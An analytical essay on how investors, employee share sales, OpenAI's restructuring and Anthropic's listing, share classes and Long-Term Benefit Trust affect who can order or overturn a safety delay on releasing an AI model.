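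Stockholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties, but few would want to force a delay that cost them money. Obsolete reported in 2025 that legal scholars could find no case in which a Delaware court had enforced a company's public benefit.

An attorney general also has to find out about a problem in time. California can meet senior company staff every quarter and the nonprofit's mission committee twice a year, and the company must publish a progress report at least once a year. But the 21-day notice covers changes in control, mission and location, not model releases, so OpenAI could release a model between quarterly meetings without telling the state beforehand.

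The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, although he returned within days. Nadella testified that he had not known of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. A foundation with few staff of its own would have to rely heavily on the company for technical evidence that a model was unsafe.

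### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He had originally sought more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit. Three weeks before the trial, he asked instead for the gains to go to the nonprofit, and for the court to remove Altman and unwind the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted the court to keep supervising OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising, which could have given a judge a direct say in whether OpenAI released a model.

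OpenAI replied that this would displace the attorneys general, who had spent more than a year reviewing the deal and still supervised the nonprofit. It also noted that Musk had not tried to block the final deal before it closed, and that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, had testified that his concerns were about earlier restructurings, not this one.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust. Musk promised to appeal. The verdict left the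 restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

The exhibits are more useful than the verdict for judging investors' influence. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's second investment, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Other documents cover two investor requests with deadlines, the 2022 revenue target and the restructuring that SoftBank's 2025 financing (code-named Project Sakura) required by the end of the year. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and describes no request to shorten safety tests or to release a particular model by a set date. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits and had a strong reason to include such a request if they had found one.

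### Did the deadlines weaken the nonprofit or help regulators?

The answer depends partly on whether one compares the settlement with OpenAI's old structure or with its first plan to replace it.

| | Old structure, late 2024 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | No nonprofit oversight | Nonprofit appoints and removes directors |
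| Duty on safety issues | Mission before profit | Balance mission and other interests | Mission only |
| Duty on other issues | Mission before profit | Balance mission and other interests | Balance mission and other interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Safety committee's power to halt a release | Set by the nonprofit's board | No known guarantee | Agreed with California |

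The nonprofit lost a great deal in the restructuring. It gave up its claim to profits above the caps on investors' returns, and the company's directors may now balance the mission against profit on everything except safety and security. The deadlines very likely contributed to these losses, because OpenAI needed far more cash than it earned and its investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI might have restructured anyway, since it was competing for money with labs that didn't cap investors' returns, but without the deadlines it would have had less reason to finish by the end of 2025.

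The old structure also gave the nonprofit's board less control in practice than it had legally. The board had full legal control of the company when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but two of its directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the release from social media. A board cannot delay a release it learns about only afterward. The rule that gives the safety committee's chair access to the company's board meetings could fix part of that problem.

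The settlement was clearly better for safety than OpenAI's first plan, and regulators deserve much of the credit. According to Delaware's announcement, OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed both versions, welcomed the mission-only rule as a critical foundation.

It is less certain whether the deadlines helped the regulators. In principle, they should have given OpenAI a reason to accept safety terms that cost little cash, because a court order that lasted past the deadline could have cut SoftBank's investment by $10 billion or more, even if the attorney general never won the lawsuit. However, neither state's published terms mention SoftBank, and both attorneys general could have sued without a deadline.

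The deadline may also have put pressure on California. OpenAI was a large employer, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and economic growth. Its first numbered commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An attorney general who let the deadline pass might have been blamed for driving investment away.

The caps probably disappeared so quickly because of investors' deadlines, and the nonprofit probably kept control because of the attorneys general. Any bargaining power the regulators gained from SoftBank's deadline ended when SoftBank paid in December 2025. If California now believed that OpenAI had ignored its safety committee, the state would have to go to court, and OpenAI would no longer risk losing SoftBank's money if the case dragged on.

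## How private share sales relieve or create pressure

SoftBank, Thrive Capital and other investors have also bought OpenAI shares from its staff. In these secondary sales, existing shares change hands and the company gets no new money. Anthropic's staff have sold shares in the same way. By June 2026, employees of the two labs had cashed out $14 billion between them, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Such sales let people cash out years before a listing, which could make them more relaxed about a delay. But the sales could also give staff a new reason to worry about anything that lowers the share price.

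### How a private sale works

Labs usually organize staff sales as tender offers, in which many holders can sell at one price during a fixed period. The company and the lead buyer normally agree on the price beforehand, often using the price from the latest funding round, and employees can only accept it or keep their shares. The company also decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. If staff offer $1.5 billion of shares and the buyers want only $1 billion, each seller might sell two-thirds of what they offered.

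In a buyback, the company itself buys the shares. It gains no new shareholder but has less cash afterward. If a lab were spending $20 billion a year more than it earned, a $7 billion buyback would use up enough cash to cover that shortfall for about four months. The lab might need that cash during a long delay.

Outsiders who cannot buy a lab's shares directly sometimes invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold a stake in another company. Investors own part of the vehicle, and the vehicle owns the shares, or owns part of another vehicle that does. These investors normally have no vote at the lab and no direct dealings with it. SmartAsset, a personal finance site, warns that private deals like these can involve extra fees and uncertain ownership rights. Private shares have no daily market price, so buyers and sellers rely heavily on the valuation in the latest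 funding round.

A private company can usually refuse to recognize a transfer of its shares. The share marketplace Forge arranges sales only with the company's approval, and Anthropic has warned against transfers it has not approved. Anthropic may still not have controlled every transfer. In May 2026, *Anthropic, PBC*, a page on the small tracking site IPO Monitor, counted 16 regulatory filings by investment vehicles with a stake in the company, though Anthropic may have approved some of those stakes. A lab can use its right of refusal to keep out buyers who would oppose a delay, or to punish employees who criticize it.

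### Why a sale could work either way

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of a lab's shares and needs $1 million to buy a house. If the employee can sell only after a listing, a safety delay that postpones the listing also postpones the purchase. A tender offer that lets the employee sell $2 million of shares means the purchase no longer has to wait for the listing. The other $8 million is still at stake, but the employee doesn't need it by a certain date.

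Now suppose the tender offer is due to close next month when the lab announces that it will withhold its best model. If the buyers cut their price by 20%, the employee receives $400,000 less from the planned sale. If they withdraw, the employee gets nothing until another offer comes, perhaps a year later.

Staff should become more patient once a sale is complete, but less patient while one is pending. A lab that holds a sale every year depends less on a listing, but bad news becomes expensive around the date of each sale. Controlling who may sell also gives the lab power over employees, because shares they can't sell are of little use if they need cash.

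### The sale that was pending when OpenAI fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive while investors led by Thrive were preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of $86 billion. They planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. The Information reported that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed as early as December. OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled since April, when it was about $28 billion, according to HRKatha, a human resources news site.

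By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that after Microsoft announced it would hire Altman, venture firms feared their stakes in OpenAI could become worthless.

Thrive had not yet paid for the staff's shares, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*. Because this was a share sale rather than a funding round, Thrive could withhold money from the employees instead of the company, and their resignations could have ruined OpenAI.

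Besides relying on the tender offer, Thrive joined Microsoft and the investment firm Tiger Global in pressing OpenAI to bring Altman back and replace the board. The investors also reviewed a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor, who later became the board's chair. Some investors considered suing the existing directors. Microsoft was willing to see Altman return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent another upheaval, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*.

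Most employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back. The Information reported that the sale resumed at the same valuation as soon as he returned. OpenAI then gave staff an extra month, until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to sell.

These events fit the idea that a pending sale puts pressure on a board, but they do not show how much of the revolt was about money. Many employees were loyal to Altman or feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Microsoft had also offered them jobs. An employee who cared only about the tender offer would have wanted to threaten to resign without actually doing so, since mass resignations would have ended the sale.

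The board also did not fire Altman to hold back a model. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was "a breakdown in communication" and not a response to the company's safety practices. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

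A board that delayed one model with its chief executive's support would probably face much less resistance than OpenAI's board did in 2023, because staff would keep their leader and their jobs. Buyers in a pending tender offer might still ask for a lower price. But the 2023 directors lost within days even though they had full legal control of OpenAI and investors had no votes. If investors and most staff both opposed a delay, a board's legal authority might not be enough to maintain it.

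### OpenAI's terms for departing staff

Outsiders often depend on people who have worked at a lab to learn whether it has kept a safety promise. In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had tied former employees' equity to a promise not to criticize the company. The exit agreement imposed a lifelong ban on criticism and forbade them to acknowledge that the ban existed, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

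OpenAI's staff held units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested over time, so employees gradually earned the right to keep them. But according to a termination letter, departing staff had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. This was a serious threat because equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) pointed out.

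Former staff also risked losing access to tender offers, which could be costly even if they kept their units. Suppose a former employee had units worth $2 million and could otherwise sell them only at a listing three years away. At a discount rate of 20%, and with no change in price, the proceeds would be worth about $1.16 million today, so missing the tender offer would cost that person about $840,000. If the price rose by 20% a year, the gain would offset the discount, but the former employee would still have no cash from the units until the listing and would bear three more years of risk.

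Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but OpenAI had that power whether or not he knew about it.

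OpenAI withdrew the terms quickly. On May 23 it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In June it told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. In earlier offers, it had penalized former employees who joined competitors, Fortune (2024) reported.

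The rules had loosened by the next sale, in late 2024, when SoftBank offered $210 a share. Each person could sell up to $10 million in shares, though OpenAI guaranteed former staff a smaller amount. Fortune noted that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

This episode is the clearest evidence that a lab can use private share sales to control its staff. Under the old terms, a former employee who said publicly that OpenAI had skipped a promised safety test could have lost millions of dollars. It is not known whether the terms ever stopped anyone from warning about a particular model, and such a case would have been hard to discover because of a rule against mentioning the agreement. OpenAI has withdrawn the threat, but it still decides when to hold a sale and who can take part.

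### FTX's forced sale of its Anthropic stake

A large shareholder may have to sell before a lab is ready to go public, as FTX did after it went bankrupt. In March 2024 its estate filed to sell 29.5 million Anthropic shares, two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The price was about $30 a share, which implied a valuation of about $17 billion for Anthropic, since FTX's whole stake was roughly 8% of the company.

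| Buyer | Shares | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment | 16.6 million | $500 million |
| Jane Street | 3.3 million | $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | Nearly 1.5 million | $44 million |
| 21 or so others | About 8 million | $240 million |

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. ATIC, Anthropic's largest new shareholder from the sale, was therefore probably a more patient investor than FTX's bankrupt estate.

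It is unclear whether the buyers received voting rights. Anthropic says that in its current share structure, a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Under a rule like that, a forced sale could give votes to investors the lab had not chosen. The effect in this case would have been small, because ATIC bought only about 3% of the company.

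There is no sign that the FTX estate pressed Anthropic to release a model or go public early. It could get its money by selling its shares to someone else. The hurried sale cost FTX's creditors the later rise in Anthropic's value. By the day after its listing in 2026, Anthropic was worth more than 60 times the valuation implied by the estate's sale, although the buyers gained less than that because the company had issued many new shares in the meantime.

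Selling was easy partly because investors were eager to own AI companies. An estate that had to sell a small lab's shares during a slump might find no buyer at a reasonable price, and might then have to push for a sale of the whole company.

### Employee sales in 2025 and 2026

The labs' staff sales grew quickly. OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was more than six times the size Thrive had originally planned for 2023.

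| Sale | Valuation | Amount | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years; up to $30 million each |
| Anthropic, plan from February 2026 | At least $350 billion | $5–6 billion planned | Outside investors | Current and former staff with at least a year's service |
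| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | $7 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff |

OpenAI authorized its staff to sell $10.3 billion of shares in the October 2025 sale, but they sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). The investors wanted more and had persuaded OpenAI to raise the limit on each employee's sales from $10 million to $30 million, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reported. Employees as a group were evidently not desperate for cash.

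About 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached the $30 million limit. Together they took $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, while the others averaged around $8 million. Someone with that much cash can wait years for a listing and can afford to resign if the lab breaks a safety promise. This is the best argument that early sales protect a lab's ability to delay. The two-year rule has the opposite effect on newer staff, who may not want to upset the company before they are allowed to sell.

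Staff who kept their shares may also have come to care more about keeping the share price high. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between the October sale and a funding round the following March, partly because of the new money raised in that round. An employee who hadn't sold would have had a large gain on paper, and so more to lose if a delay hurt the next sale.

Anthropic planned its sale alongside a funding round at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that outside investors would buy the shares and that the final size of the sale depended on how many employees chose to sell. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which suggests that a share sold in February would have fetched more than twice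 as much by then. The increase gave staff good reason to keep their remaining shares and hope for another rise.

Anthropic listed nine months after the plan became public, so early cash did not keep it private for long. The cash may have reduced the rush to sell at the listing, where existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). But a company and its bankers can limit how much existing holders sell, so the small number is weak evidence that few wanted to sell.

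A staff sale can also replace patient shareholders with less patient ones. Like the new investors in a continuation fund, someone who bought OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation had less reason to be patient than an employee who received them when the company was worth $28 billion. Buying a few staff shares does not give an investor control of a lab, but the buyers matter more if the lab may also need their money in its next funding round, as with Thrive and SoftBank.

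Employee sales also do little for the venture funds that already own shares. A general partner who needs to show distributions has to arrange a separate sale or use a continuation fund. Employees may therefore be comfortable with a delayed exit while a fund is still waiting for its money.

OpenAI bought back shares from its employees in August 2026, at the same valuation as its March funding round. It had filed confidentially for a listing in June, and observers disagreed about what the buyback meant for that plan. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* suggested that a listing might not be close, because staff could now get cash without one. Zhao Ying's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, presented the buyback as preparation for a listing and noted that Anthropic's progress toward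 its own listing was adding to the time pressure on OpenAI. Both could be right if OpenAI wanted to list soon but also wanted its staff to be able to wait.

The buyback cost about 6% of the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March. It left OpenAI with slightly less money to get through a long delay, but it brought in no outside investors who had bought shares at an $852 billion valuation and would want a quick return.

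## Anthropic's stock market listing and who can still order a delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A listing gives venture funds a way to exit, so it should remove much of the pressure that a fund's end date can create. But it also brings in new shareholders, who see the share price every day. Anthropic rewrote its voting rules just before the listing to limit these shareholders' influence, and the new rules affect who could order a delay and who could overturn one.

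### The offering

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 18 it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then used an option to buy another 147 million. The final total was 1,127 million shares, sold for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock directly from Anthropic at the same price.

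Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares, about 2%. The seven founders sold all of these, and each received roughly $280 million before fees. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering, but no venture fund sold any shares.

Each founder still owned about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. If a delay cut the share price by 20%, each stake would lose about $4 billion in value. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stakes, charities would bear about $3.2 billion of that loss. Even a founder who cares little about personal wealth might therefore hesitate to order a delay, because charities would receive less.

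Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. With the $131 billion it held before the listing, Anthropic would have nearly $250 billion, though much of that will go on computing power. Investors who threatened to refuse new money during a delay would therefore have much less leverage over Anthropic than over a lab running short of cash.

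### When existing holders can sell

Most existing holders had to accept a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, according to the final prospectus as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors and officers other than the founders |
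| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| After later earnings reports | The rest, in batches roughly two weeks apart |

Staff could sell first, and their 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, nearly twice what employees of Anthropic and OpenAI together had cashed out by June. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's finance chief, Rao (2026), reported selling 830,000 shares on November 27 for about $75 million. He kept 2 million shares and held options on more than 11 million others. Executives like him no longer need a particular product launch to get cash, but they still stand to gain or lose a great deal when the share price moves.

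Venture funds had to wait until at least December 15 to sell, and early reports suggest that they were in no hurry. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that at least four firms were in line to make ten times their money or more. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, describes two of the largest venture holdings. But the lock-up still kept these funds from selling in early December, so the reports are evidence only of what they intended.

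Once a lock-up ends, shareholders may sell but don't have to do so immediately. Suppose Anthropic announced on December 14 that it would withhold its next model, and the shares fell by 20%. A fund with years left could wait for the price to recover. A general partner who planned to distribute shares to limited partners that week, in time to raise the next fund, would have to record a distribution worth 20% less. The listing therefore means that funds no longer have to wait for an exit, but the share price in a particular month still matters to some of them.

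The biggest lock-up release comes just after the annual results. The 1.7 billion shares released then would be worth about $141 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall shortly beforehand would cost their owners $14 billion on paper. Few of these owners would have to sell that week, and Anthropic has spread the remaining releases over the following months. If every lock-up had ended on one day, many more shareholders would have had the same reason to dislike bad news just before it.

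### The five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary holders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly corporate partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
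| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's biggest business partners hold Class N shares, which keep them out of its elections. After the listing there were about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, so 42% of the stock had no general vote. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the buyer normally gets votes that Amazon could not use.

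Some partners can pressure Anthropic in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a long delay made Anthropic miss a target, Google could withhold money without casting a vote. Zinner says only $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after it bought shares in November, a small amount compared with the cash Anthropic now has. Zinner also notes that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

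Class F gives the founders control of any general vote on which they agree. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 22% of that class. Those shares add almost 11 percentage points to the 50.1% from Class F, giving them about 61% of the general vote. If they gave away 80% of their Class A shares, as they have pledged, and the new owners voted independently, the founders would still have about 52%. Issuing new shares cannot dilute the Class F vote, so the founders would keep their majority if Anthropic raised money from the public again.

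The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the supervoting power was meant to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. In its filing, Anthropic warned buyers that their votes would usually make no difference, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, describes the offer to the public as shares that give buyers no say.

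Investors have accepted similar terms at other companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms, so these figures don't prove that founder control improves returns. They do suggest that Anthropic could keep outsiders from voting without scaring them away.

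### Who elects the seven directors

According to Zinner, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The general vote fills the other three. Public shareholders can take part in that vote, but the founders can choose all three directors if they vote together.

Venture investors used to have their own seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as of early October. Common stockholders had elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

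Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director in that investors' seat. On a full board of seven, 61% means five, so the trust's four directors could not have made those decisions without at least one other vote. A private agreement listed the decisions, and nobody has shown that they included releasing or withholding a model. By October the charter no longer contained the rule, and the listing then ended the preferred stockholders' separate right to a seat. Venture investors thus gave up their most direct formal influence over Anthropic in return for shares they could sell.

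The trust's right to a majority gives it much less control when it leaves a seat empty. While the seat was vacant, the board had three trust-appointed directors and three others, so a vote on a delay could have ended in a tie, which the charter then in force let the chief executive break.

The trust has room for five trustees and had four at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four has a financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Under those rules, neither the founders nor investors can simply vote a trustee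 out, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

Anthropic describes the trustees in its filing as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is known mainly for work in that field. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, but they would still have to choose between Anthropic's judgment that a model was safe and an outsider's warning that it was not. People with long careers in public health, defense and central banking may be good at resisting pressure but might still find that choice very hard.

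Two rules could reduce the founders' power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split of the Class A votes. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore let Class A holders, including the founders themselves, fill the three general seats. The Class F share also disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The trust's Class T share does not expire, so the trust would continue to elect a majority of the board after the founders left.

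### Who can stop a release

The trust can choose most of Anthropic's board, but it does not manage the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the filing states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make deployment decisions, and the trust has to approve only those whose justification relies heavily on the risks rivals' models already pose.

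Investors would have little power to overturn a delay that Amodei and Anthropic's other founders wanted. Amazon and Google have no votes that could remove Amodei, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and venture funds no longer have their own director. The trust's four directors could dismiss him if they all agreed, but the trust gives them no financial reason to do so. Shareholders could sue, but public benefit corporation law gives an informed and disinterested board plenty of room to defend a delay.

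Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. Ordinarily, the trustees could not order him to stop, but they could ask the four directors they had elected to vote for a delay. All four would have to agree in order to outvote the other three directors. If one refused, the vote would fail by three to four. The trust could then remove that director and appoint another, but Anthropic might release the model in the meantime. Withdrawing the model later would not undo any harm it had already caused.

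The protection is therefore stronger against investors than against founders. Investors would find it extremely hard to force unwilling founders to release a model. The trustees could force unwilling founders to delay one, but only if they had good information before the release, moved quickly and kept all four directors united. A trustee who first heard about a dangerous model from a news report would be in the same position as OpenAI's directors when ChatGPT came out.

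Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus doesn't make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. Anthropic's safety policy partly answers the question of who decides, but management can propose changes to that policy much more easily than anyone can change the share structure.

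### How founders and employees could override the trust

Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details and, according to AI Lab Watch, had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The charter in force in October did not by itself let anyone dismantle the trust without its consent. As loops explains, converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

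Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On his reading, an override would need the support of both groups. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing and which carries votes only on certain protections written into the structure.

1. The founders would have to agree among themselves, because otherwise the Class F vote would follow the Class A holders.
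2. They would use the Class F vote and their own Class A shares to supply about 61% of the general vote. If the rules required more than that, they would need other Class A holders too.
3. Employees would have to approve the change through Class E. The founders have no votes in that class, so they could not carry it alone.

Corporate partners would have no general vote at any of these stages. This resolves much of AI Lab Watch's worry about investors. In 2023 it was reasonable to fear that Amazon, Google and a few venture firms might abolish a trust that cost them money. After the listing, they would first have to persuade the founders and then the staff.

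Employees are much less certain to protect the trust. Many joined Anthropic because it promised to be careful, and some might refuse to weaken the trust however much money they stood to make. But staff also own a lot of stock. If a delay ordered by the trust cut the share price by a fifth, someone with $10 million of shares would lose $2 million. That person might believe founders who said the trustees had misjudged the risk.

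OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in November 2023. They had no vote, so most of them threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman. Anthropic's employees could help the founders defeat the trust in a formal vote without giving up their jobs. That makes a revolt less destructive but may also make it easier to join. A formal vote takes longer than the four days it took OpenAI's board to give way, and the trustees could use that time to explain publicly why they wanted to wait.

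### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* mainly argues that the law alone does not make directors protect the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public when they decide whether to deploy a system, but they do not have to answer to it. A director whom stockholders can replace has an obvious reason to put stockholders first. The trust is meant to change that by letting people with no money at stake choose most of the board.

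Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, call this an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". They were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they had a reason to present it favorably. Two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that Anthropic names on the cover of its listing documents.

Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. This is fair, since outsiders cannot readily enforce any duty on the trust to intervene. Even with weak powers, good trustees might achieve more than timid ones with strong powers, because the directors they choose would know what the trustees expected of them.

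Some criticism of the trust is out of date. In 2023 the trust elected only some of the board, but it has since gained the right to elect a majority. It kept that right through the largest stock market listing in history, although Anthropic could have argued to investors that the arrangement was too strange for a public company. But Anthropic has not yet had a public dispute in which the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not. Until it does, the best evidence of who can order a delay is the text of the rules, which gives the trust real power over the board but leaves most release decisions with management.

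### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In its filing, Anthropic warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Facebook's listing filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also reminded buyers on the cover page of its duties as a public benefit corporation.

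Such statements would make it hard for a shareholder who sued after a delay to claim that Anthropic had promised to put profit first. They also discourage investors who could not tolerate lower profits for the sake of safety. But disclosing a risk, however serious, does not oblige Anthropic to withhold anything.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. That may have been good salesmanship, but it could make a future delay harder. An investor who bought shares expecting an ordinary technology company would be more surprised, and more likely to sell, if Anthropic held back its best model for a year.

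Anthropic also made clear that it does not intend to slow down alone. Dario Amodei has argued that the leading labs should pace the development of the most powerful models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally, but thinks the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. This fits the Responsible Scaling Policy, which does not firmly commit Anthropic to waiting when a careless rival is close behind.

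The most important passage for a delay commitment may be about Anthropic's business. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. The policy's conditional promise to wait covers the models that could do this, so keeping the promise would mean holding back the work that Anthropic says its success depends on.

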